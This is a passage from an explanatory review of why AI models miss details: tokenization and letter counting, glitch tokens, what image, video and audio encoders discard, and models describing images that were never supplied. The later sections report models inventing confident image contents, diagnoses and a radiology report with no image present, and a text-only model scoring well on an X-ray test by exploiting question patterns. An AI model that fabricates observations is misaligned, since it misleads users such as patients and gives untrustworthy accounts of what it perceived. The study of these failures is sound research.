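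Conde and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can overcome the obstacle. They asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15% of them wrong. After further training on a separate set of words, with no change to how words were split into tokens, it got 0.7% wrong. They suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and then added them up. Training on r also cut its errors on m from 12% to 1.6%, although the training included no counts of m. The model probably knew much of the spelling already and learned to use it. Errors on the letter a, however, stayed near 13%.

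*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) varied how text was split into tokens by pairing each English word with a random string of the same length, such as "xqfb" for a four-letter word. Tokenizers have few long entries that match random strings, so they split them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for the English words. Of 197 comparisons across eight open models, six tasks and different prompts, 25 showed a reliable difference. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, whereas the English words should have been easier if familiarity with a word were what helped.

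The lengths match in most of these tasks, so the comparison is good evidence that smaller tokens make characters easier to work with. However, 172 of the 197 comparisons showed no reliable difference.

Larni and colleagues also report that when models were asked to count the characters in a string, accuracy fell from 98% for English words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. This result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder for other reasons. Length also complicates their comparison of English words with random strings of equal token count, because the random strings are shorter. The models got 43 of the 44 one-token words right, even though a word such as "terminal" reaches them as a single number that shows none of its letters, presumably because they had learned the lengths of common words as facts. The typical mistakes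 were on rarer words split into several tokens. For example, Gemma 4 31B answered eleven instead of ten for "undeclared", which its tokenizer had split into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

Tokenization explains why a model has to learn spelling and why it struggles to locate letters inside long tokens. Whether it miscounts the letters in "strawberry" depends more on its training and on whether it writes them out. GPT-4o's error rate could not have fallen from 15% to under 1% if tokenization made it impossible to learn which letters a token contains.

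### Current models, with and without reasoning

The letter benchmarks do not cover the latest leading commercial models. The newest models tested are GPT-4o in *CHARBENCH* and o3 and others of its generation in *TASE*. *SyntaxBench* covers recent open models, but none with more than 32 billion parameters. Among these open models, the larger ones did better. With four worked examples and no reasoning, Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 70% of strings at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion.

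Reasoning had mixed effects. It made no noticeable difference to Gemma 4 31B on the four tasks where the model was already near the top. When Qwen3.6-27B had to identify palindromes with four worked examples, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95% to 89%, mainly because it rejected more real palindromes. With no examples, reasoning raised its accuracy from 92% to 96%. Every model did poorly, with or without reasoning, at extracting the characters between given start and end positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best score with four examples was under 7%.

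A related test of newer commercial models involves no hidden letters. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row step by step and recorded the length beyond which each model was wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Models went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong within a narrow range of lengths.

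Dai and Fan could switch reasoning on and off in 77 of the models. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Some models improved a lot and others got worse. In a different task, which involved tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models and raised the median limit more than fourfold. Dai and Fan explain the difference by what a model can write down. When tracking objects, it can write "the cup is now on the left" and check this against the text, but when counting, it cannot match "40 so far" to a place in a row of identical-looking items.

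A spelled-out word is easier because its letters mostly differ, so the model can check each one against its place, and because even the longest ordinary words are well short of 50 letters. The limit Dai and Fan measured therefore does not explain errors with "strawberry" or "seventeen".

Such errors still turn up in consumer products. In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, kept finding P's in the word "Google". Yank-Jacobs doubts the usual explanation because "strawberry" is so common that its tokens must be familiar however the word is split. Anecdotes like these do not give an error rate, since people share the failures and ignore the correct answers. The product may also be running a weaker model than its name suggests, as happened with "seventeen". Husk asked why repeated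 objections had not led the voice mode to consult the stronger model, and Landymore reports that the OpenAI employee called this a good point. The objections signalled that something was wrong, but the system had no rule for acting on them.

### Tokens that training missed

A model learns almost nothing about a few of its tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens. In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, and got back "distribute". The name was a single token because it was common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer, but it was rare or missing in the text used to train the model.

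During training, a token's row in the embedding table changes mainly when the token appears, so the rows of tokens that almost never appear stay close to their starting values. These rows still differ from one another, but they contain little information about which string each token stands for. The model has also had almost no training in producing these tokens, so when a user asks it to repeat one, a more common word can easily be the most probable output. The reply reads normally, and nothing in it shows that the model has replaced the original.

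Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to search a model's vocabulary for these tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) applies it by adding a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training text. The average of their embeddings shows what an untrained embedding looks like, and real tokens with similar embeddings are suspected of being undertrained. This test flagged far fewer tokens in a vocabulary whose last tenth included tokens spanning several words than in one built by ordinary byte-pair encoding.

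*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues that examined 182,517 tokens in seven models and found that glitch tokens form dense clusters in the embedding table. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), two later detectors test the model as it runs. GlitchProber uses unusual activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model's next-token predictions very uncertain.

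Glitch tokens differ from the letters in "berry" because they can disturb the model's internal numbers each time they appear, whereas an ordinary token gives no sign that its spelling will matter. A system that monitored those numbers could detect the faulty input. Developers can also scan the whole vocabulary for glitch tokens in advance, because it is finite. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the model unchanged and splits the affected text into different tokens.

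### Reading bytes instead

A model can avoid the whole problem by reading bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. Each unaccented English letter is one byte, so "strawberry" becomes ten numbers, and the number for r appears three times. The model has to learn only 256 entries, most of which appear constantly in training, and no long string can become a single token that is rarely seen in training. ByT5 reads bytes, and a similar model, CANINE, reads characters. Larni and colleagues note that both are more robust on character tasks than models that use ordinary tokens.

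The main drawback of working one character at a time is that sequences get longer. In Conde and colleagues' example, the answer "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes six tokens but 30 characters, including spaces, so a model that writes one character at a time needs 30 steps instead of six. A standard transformer compares every position with every earlier one, so five times the length also means about 25 times as many comparisons. Designs such as CANINE avoid some of this computation by shortening the sequence inside the network. Kaushal and Mahowald add that access to characters has not always improved results, even on tasks where it would be expected to help, and suggest that ordinary models may already have learned enough about spelling.

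Bytes also do not always match what people see. The letter ü usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three. Those three bytes do not encode the components that models must count in *TASE*, so a model that reads bytes would still have to learn which components each character has. A program can calculate the letters in a Korean syllable block from its code, but a model would have to learn that calculation too.

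Byte-level input also would not fix counting errors that occur when every item is already visible. In Dai and Fan's tests, one leading model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), although each a was visible to it in both cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash often missed by exactly 100 once it passed its limit, as if it had dropped a hundred but kept the rest of the count. Two models asked only to copy the row also began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

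## What image, video and audio encoders discard

The tokenizers of GPT models can reproduce any text exactly, but most image, video and audio encoders lose some of their input. What an encoder keeps depends on how much of the input it accepts and on what its training rewarded. Sometimes a model seems unable to perceive a detail that its encoder kept, because the model fails to use that information.

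### How a picture becomes a list of numbers

Many open models use a vision encoder from the CLIP family, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. The original CLIP encoders accept only small square images, 224 or 336 pixels on a side, according to *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026). A 224-pixel square has 0.6% as many pixels as a 4K screenshot, so some systems cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately.

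In CLIP's B/32 version, each patch of the square is 32 pixels wide and contains 3,072 colour values, which the encoder's first step reduces to 768 numbers. Two patches can therefore look different and still produce almost the same numbers. The L/14 version uses patches 14 pixels wide, with 588 colour values each, and gives every patch 1,024 numbers, so this step doesn't have to lose any information. At the end, CLIP also summarises the whole picture in a single list of 512 numbers in B/32 and 768 in L/14.

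What goes into the summary depends on contrastive training, which teaches the encoder to match images with captions. A second encoder turns the captions into lists of the same length. For a batch of images and their captions, the software computes a similarity s between every image and every caption. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)) ]

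where s(i, i) is its similarity to its own caption and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The penalty is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the others.

Suppose a training batch includes a picture of a dog facing left on a lawn and one of a dog facing right on a beach, captioned "a dog on a lawn" and "a dog on a beach". The encoder can match each picture to its caption by representing the lawn and the beach. Representing which way the dogs face doesn't improve the matching unless some caption mentions it. Length limits remove further detail from the captions. One encoder in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* reads only 16 tokens of text, which truncated 15% of the 5,000 test captions.

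An encoder trained this way can discard what captions leave out, but it doesn't have to. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, 2025) found that many encoders retained traces of how a photo was taken and processed, which captions seldom mention. Those traces could even overshadow what the photo showed.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for details that CLIP loses by comparing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. From two large image collections they picked out pairs that scored above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, and they called these "CLIP-blind pairs". The second encoder is essential, because CLIP's own numbers give no hint that a pair it rates as nearly identical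 looks different. (A later section discusses comparing encoders while a system is in use.)

The researchers then inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. Random guessing would score 25%. People got 95.7% of the questions right, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people. A model that cannot tell the pictures apart can score below the guessing rate because, if it gives the same answer for both, it gets one wrong and earns nothing for the pair.

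Tong and colleagues grouped the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. They tested ten CLIP-style encoders on their own by having them match two pictures with two descriptions. Small input size was not the main problem, because the original L/14 encoder got 19.3% of the pairs right and its version for larger images got 20.0%. The best encoder, with more than twice as many parameters as L/14, got 39.3%, but its version for larger images got 34.8%.

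They also concluded that bigger encoders and more training data helped with only two of the patterns, colour and condition. That finding is less certain because each pattern has just 15 pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that a single pair moves a pattern's score by 6.67 points.

Models have since improved on MMVP. The score tracker Wizwand lists a top accuracy of 86.3%. If that is the share of individual questions answered correctly, about 41 of the 300 answers were wrong, and the share of pairs with both answers correct could be anywhere from 73% to 86%. Even 73% would be far above the 2024 results.

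It is less clear how much CLIP contributed to the original failure. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, had scores on the nine patterns that correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. This is consistent with CLIP's weaknesses causing theirs, but some patterns may be harder for any model. Mixing DINOv2's output into LLaVA's input gave better evidence of CLIP's role, because it improved LLaVA's answers to MMVP questions, though it also made the model worse at following instructions.

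However, a similarity of 0.95 leaves some difference for a later stage to use. LLaVA's language model also receives the separate lists for the patches rather than CLIP's summary of the picture, and two pictures with similar summaries can still differ in the patches around the dog's head. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that when they weakened the exchange of information between patches, the language model could largely make up for it.

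### Different pictures, same response

CLIP-blind pairs are natural pictures that an encoder represents similarly. Researchers can also construct inputs to test how different two pictures can look and still produce the same response in a network.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that they could run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 class scores, which determine the answer, and many other numbers that have no effect on it. The researchers combined the class scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A search for such pictures also worked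 on another standard network, though the scores matched only approximately.

This network is reversible, so it erases nothing internally, and the difference between the two pictures remains in the ignored numbers. But a confidence score computed from the class scores would be identical for both pictures.

They blame the usual training objective. Let y be the correct label, z₁ the class scores and z₂ the ignored numbers. The information that the picture x contains about the label then splits into two parts:

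I(y; x) = I(y; z₁) + I(y; z₂ | z₁)

Training increases the information about the label in the numbers the network uses to classify, but does not penalise leaving some of it in the numbers the network ignores. If several features indicate the right class, the network can do well by using only one, but it then fails when someone changes the others. In a simple test, researchers trained a network to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the network's answer. Their remedy adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the network to make those predictions fail.

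Engineers often train classifiers to give the same answer when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, which is another remedy that can backfire. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such training can make a network more likely to ignore changes that alter what the picture shows.

In the study of colour vision, two physically different lights are "metamers" if they look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network's internal numbers at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a natural picture. All later stages then matched too, because they depend only on that stage's output.

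Participants sorted the resulting pictures, many of which looked like noise, into 16 object categories. Their accuracy fell to near chance as the metamers were made from later stages, although the networks still classified these pictures as they had the originals. The same happened with all ten image networks in the main tests and with networks trained without labels.

When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually could not either, so much of what a network ignores seems specific to that network. Users rarely submit pictures like these, so metamers do not measure how often a network confuses ordinary pictures.

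### Content that exists only in motion

The number of frames a video model receives varies widely. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro at one frame per second, GPT-5 with 50 frames per video and Qwen3-VL with 64 or 512. Spread evenly over an hour-long video, 50 frames are 72 seconds apart. Raising the frame count from 64 to 512 improved the average accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model by only 2 to 4 points, so missing frames probably explain few of its errors on that test.

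*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces 451 videos in which no single frame shows anything recognisable. Each frame consists of random black and white specks. To hide a word, the specks inside its letters are made to scroll one way and those outside the other way. People group the specks that move together and read the word at once, but it disappears when they pause the video. Other videos hide objects or moving scenes in similar ways.

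Six participants identified 98% of the videos correctly. All the models scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, and telling them to reason about changes over time did not help. The models often answered anyway, and Qwen models kept replying "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

Sampling too few frames is enough to make people fail too. Their accuracy was about 95% at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and 0% at 1. But four of the models scored 0% at every rate up to 30. Two models that were trained further on 400 of the videos did no better on new videos.

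In another experiment, conventional software calculated where the motion changed direction and drew those edges onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52%. Both models stayed below 4% on the moving scenes, where the edges were fragmented.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' designs lack a way to extract shape from motion. Image shrinking could also contribute. The specks are one to three pixels wide in frames 960 pixels across, so a model that shrinks the frames to 336 pixels blends most of the smallest specks into grey before the encoder receives them. The drawn edges would still be visible after shrinking, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

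Two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, failed to learn to detect whether a video contained a hidden shape, even when trained only for that task. Their training error stayed at about 0.7, the penalty for always giving a probability of 50%. A network can usually memorise examples that it can tell apart, so this suggests that the difference between videos with and without the shape never reached the part of the network that made the decision, although a poor training set-up could have the same effect.

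*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured whether encoders respond differently to noise that stays the same from frame to frame and noise that keeps changing. V-JEPA 2.1, a newer encoder, showed a slight difference of 0.014 in cosine similarity. The difference was 0.001 for VideoMAEv2 and almost zero for V-JEPA 2 and VideoPrism.

Models do better with ordinary footage but still have trouble with time. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as reversed actions. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL caught 56.2% of spatial anomalies, compared with 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but both caught just under 3% of temporal ones. Models often described shuffled frames as one smooth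 action.

Two later results suggest that the weakness is not permanent. *The TIME Machine* (2026) describes a motion encoder. When researchers added the encoder's output to CLIP's numbers for four frames, accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points on two of three video tasks. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to notice such differences answered 58.1% of paired questions correctly, compared with 13.3% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 13.2% when the same frames were shown in random order, so it had been using their order. However, these videos contained recognisable objects, unlike the noise videos.

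### Sound reduced to words

Some voice systems convert speech to a transcript and pass only the text to the language model. If one caller says "I'm fine" cheerfully and another says it through tears, both transcripts read "I'm fine" and the language model cannot tell the callers apart. A plain transcript also omits pauses, loudness, the speaker's voice and background sounds such as a smoke alarm. Punctuation preserves a little of the intonation, for example by marking a question. Transcription software can also add labels such as "crying", but only for sounds its developers trained it to label.

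A model that receives encoded sound instead of a transcript can get more information than the words alone. Google's service uses 32 tokens for each second of audio, while a transcript of speech at 150 words a minute takes about four. Whether the encoding preserves the speaker's tone still depends on what the encoder's training rewarded. Training only for word recognition does not reward a network for keeping the tone. As Feather and colleagues point out, recognising speech requires ignoring who is speaking and the details of their intonation.

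Feather and colleagues also made metamers for two networks trained to recognise words. Participants listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from late stages, but the networks recognised words in these metamers as well as in the original recordings. The networks responded almost identically to speech and to sounds in which people could hear no word. The experiment didn't test tone, but a network that ignores this much of a sound could easily ignore signs that a caller is crying.

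### Reading the encoder directly

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep the same answer when someone edits a classic optical illusion so that the correct answer changes. Either the encoder lost the edit or the language model did not use it, as with the three-legged ostrich.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, separated these possibilities by testing the same encoder directly and as part of a full model. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first photo and four lettered dots mark points in a second photo of the same scene, taken from a different angle or in different light. In the direct test, a program compares the encoder's numbers for the patch at the first dot with those for the patch at each lettered dot and picks the most similar. The researchers then asked the full model, in words, which lettered dot matched the first. They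 had not altered the encoder, so its numbers were the same in both tests. They also repeated the question with a blank image to see how the model would answer without any evidence.

The table shows the results with CLIP as the encoder.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another photo | 25% | 53% | 18% | 25% |
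| Decide which object is closer | 50% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Match pictures by art style | 50% | 76% | 54% | 44% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 30% | 17% | 15% |

In the first three tasks, CLIP's numbers contained useful information that the full model mostly didn't use. On the depth task, the model did no better with the picture than with a blank image. The gap between encoder and full model was even larger with DINOv2. The matching point could be identified directly from DINOv2's numbers 82% of the time, but the full model built on it was right only 17% of the time.

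A successful direct reading shows that the information is present, but the weak 30% result in the last row does not show that CLIP erased it, because a different program might extract more from the same numbers. Part of the depth-judging program's success may come from its training on other photos. The point-matching program needed no training, but the researchers gave it the positions of the dots, whereas the full model had to find the dots and read their letters first. Some of the gap between that program and the full model may therefore come from the model's trouble locating the dots.

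Fu and colleagues next looked for where the information stopped being useful. It remained usable through the connecting network and most of the language model's layers, and in some tasks it declined sharply only in the last layer. Optimising the prompt's wording barely helped. On most tasks, training the language model further helped more than doing the same to the encoder or the connecting network.

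Other tests gave similar results. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that simple probes could detect from the encoders' output whether two circles overlapped, a question the full models often got wrong. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also compared models' answers with the results of probes at the encoder, the connecting network and the language model's output.

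The gap may exist partly because language models rely on names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models compare things much better when they have names, even though probes find enough information for the comparison in both cases. When researchers taught models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes, most of the gap closed. A model can then match two shapes by name without comparing their details.

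*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common unused information is by asking two seven-billion-parameter models about the colour, material and shape of objects in more than 6,000 photos. When a model answered that a red traffic light was green, for instance, a probe checked whether the numbers for that part of the photo indicated "red" more strongly than other colours. These models compute the numbers for the image before the question can influence them, so any evidence of red could not have come from the question's wording.

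The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Those results may sometimes have reflected context rather than the object itself, so the researchers also ran the probe on versions of the photos that made the object harder to make out, for example by blurring it. They used how often the probe then found no evidence to calculate cautious lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors at twice the rate when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

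Those percentages probably would not hold for every kind of detail. Captions often mention colour, material and shape, so contrastive training rewards the encoder for preserving them. Captions less often mention which way a dog is facing, so the encoder may cause more of the errors about direction.

Making the evidence more prominent can also help without retraining. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised accuracy in four families of models by highlighting the regions their deeper layers already attended to. In *SemVink* (2025), models recognised hidden shapes in pictures only after researchers shrank the pictures. Shrinking cannot add information, so the full-size pictures must have contained the shapes too, but fine background detail seems to have obscured them.

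Outside researchers cannot run these probes on leading commercial models, whose internal numbers are not public, so they can only compare answers with and without the images. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, and 2.4% without the images. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. The small gain shows that GPT-5.5 made some use of the images, but it does not show whether the encoder lost the details needed to solve the other puzzles.

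## Missing images and other absent inputs

A missing photo, unlike a detail that an encoder has erased, can be detected from the model's input because no image tokens arrive. Yet models often describe the photo anyway, so the failure must come from how they use the information they have.

### How often models describe images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues measured this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that they never supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, floor plans and handwritten notes. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question through the companies' APIs without hinting that an image was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."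 GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates above 60% on average. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd and gave the full number of a Texas licence plate. Asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings, Gemini 3 Pro a polar ice cap on Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the dark plains of the Moon.

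The judging rule could make the mirage rate too low or too high. A reply that describes a non-existent fracture but adds "though I may be wrong" does not count as a mirage. A confident general answer would count as a mirage, because the judge did not check whether the reply described an image.

The rates also depend heavily on the wording around the question. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with the kind of instruction developers often use, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces, perhaps because the apps add safeguards. But when the researchers put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, the apps did about as badly as the interfaces. That line falsely states that an image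 exists, and only the lack of image tokens contradicts it.

In an experiment on medical images, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photo of a mole, and to give a final diagnosis. They sent each request 200 times without an image. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but diseases taken together were more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack. The request for a diagnosis may itself have prompted the model to name diseases, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, a patient whose upload failed could receive an alarming diagnosis or false reassurance. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a formal radiology report describing no abnormality in a chest X-ray it had never received.

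### Test scores without the images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding without the images. On average, the models' accuracy was 70% to 80% of what it was with the images. The figure for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its score. Some of that is luck, since guessing among five options would get 20% right, about a third of 61.5%. On a yes/no test such as VQA-RAD, which uses radiology images, guessing would get about half right. The prompts for several of the tests also included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", which left no permitted way to report a missing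 image. These scores therefore show how much the text of a question reveals about the answer, but they are little evidence of whether a model would point out the missing image if allowed to.

A model can score well on questions about images using only the text. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same test, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no X-rays to read, so it must have learned patterns in the questions and answer options. The radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 such questions, so the result shows a weakness in the test rather than skill at reading X-rays.

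Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests and changed the models' ranking on two of them. Scores on the remaining questions are useful only for comparing those models. If three models guessed independently among five options, the method would remove 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. The method also leaves each model with questions it got wrong once, which helps explain why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell to 15.4%, below random guessing.

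To test whether a model answering without an image is simply guessing, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests than when it was not told this. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that when nothing tells the model the image is missing, it draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. This is plausible, but the added instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, and the word "guess" may have encouraged less careful work. The result does show that telling a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without images.

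### What the training objective rewards

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) attributes mirages to how models learn from images, questions and answers. The argument has two steps, and the second requires an extra assumption.

The first step compares two ideal models under the log loss, the same penalty as in the example of the medicine labels. One model uses both the image V and the question Q to predict the answer A. The other ignores the image and makes the best possible prediction from the question. The difference between their average penalties is

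loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the model has the question. Suppose many training questions ask for the colour of a fire engine and the answer is "red" 99% of the time. A model that ignores the pictures and gives "red" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of only 0.08 bits, so making it use them would reduce the penalty very little. If the engines were red or yellow equally often, the penalty for ignoring the pictures would be one bit. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language model has usually been trained extensively on text before it receives any images, which makes it easier for training to improve its use of text than its use of images.

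This step explains why a model might neglect an image it has, but how far it applies depends on the questions. Across the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, including radiology, documents and video frames, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. In the fields with large gains, training on similar questions would strongly reward using the image.

Even a model that used every training image perfectly could still produce mirages, and this is where the second step comes in. If every training question comes with the right image, the penalty never depends on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong. Training neither rewards nor punishes a mirage, because the situation never arises. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

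probability of an answer without an image = average of its probability with each possible image, weighted by how likely that image is given the question

If one image is much more likely than the rest, the model answers roughly as if it had received that one. This would explain the Saturn, Mars and Moon replies if each model had a different typical image for the question. It would also explain the many diseases, since people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy. But the averaging is an assumption. The mathematics shows only that training does not determine the response, so a network could in principle respond to a missing image quite differently, for example with nonsense.

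Some developers now deliberately include examples with missing images in training, so the premise that training never covers such cases does not hold for every model either. However, web text probably contains many discussions of pictures that were lost when someone collected the text. Training a model to continue those discussions would reward it for writing as if the picture were there.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

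If a model does fill in a likely image, its hidden states might show it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They studied answers to questions that came with their images, to find out whether a model sometimes ignores an image it has.

An answer alone does not show whether the model used the image, so the researchers ran each question again without it. They labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the second answer was that the image was needed. They left out the cases in between. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not.

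These labels are proxies for what the researchers wanted to measure. A model might look at a photo of a red fire engine, answer "red", and give the same answer without the photo because most fire engines are red. The label would then be "mirage-like" even though the model had used the image.

Simple probes trained on the matched pairs predicted the label correctly 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The top of that range is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested many parts of the network and reported the one that scored best on the test data. A program that used only the words of the answers scored between 45% and 67%, so the probes seem to have picked up something beyond wording.

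Probes scored much higher, up to 98%, when they subtracted the model's internal numbers in the run without the image from those in the run with it. These probes need both runs, so they could not flag a mirage from a single ordinary answer. They may also have had a shortcut, because the label depends partly on what the model wrote in the second run.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models sometimes produce mirages by building a false internal picture and sometimes by answering from the text without representing any picture. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD. Its short questions contain little information, so a model would be more likely to invent a picture. On the two tests with more informative questions, a mixture of both causes could have made the mirages harder to detect. This evidence is indirect because the study did not test whether altering the supposed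 false picture changed the answer, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis.

### Teaching a model to decline

The explanation based on the training objective suggests including invalid images in training and rewarding the model for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a method called TIDE. In the first stage, the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model learns to match each question with the right image rather than with wrong ones. In the second, the language model trains on 3,000 questions, each with four different images: the right image, a completely black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model should answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the other three.

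They applied the method to ten open models in 15 training runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images, compared with 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. On a separate test, MMStar, one model's rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. These figures come from another AI model, which judged the answers using captions of the images. It missed few mirages but flagged many answers that human labelers did not count as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

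The researchers repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training sets to find out which examples mattered. The table's middle columns show how often the model answered as if an invalid image were the right one.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Right image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
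| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

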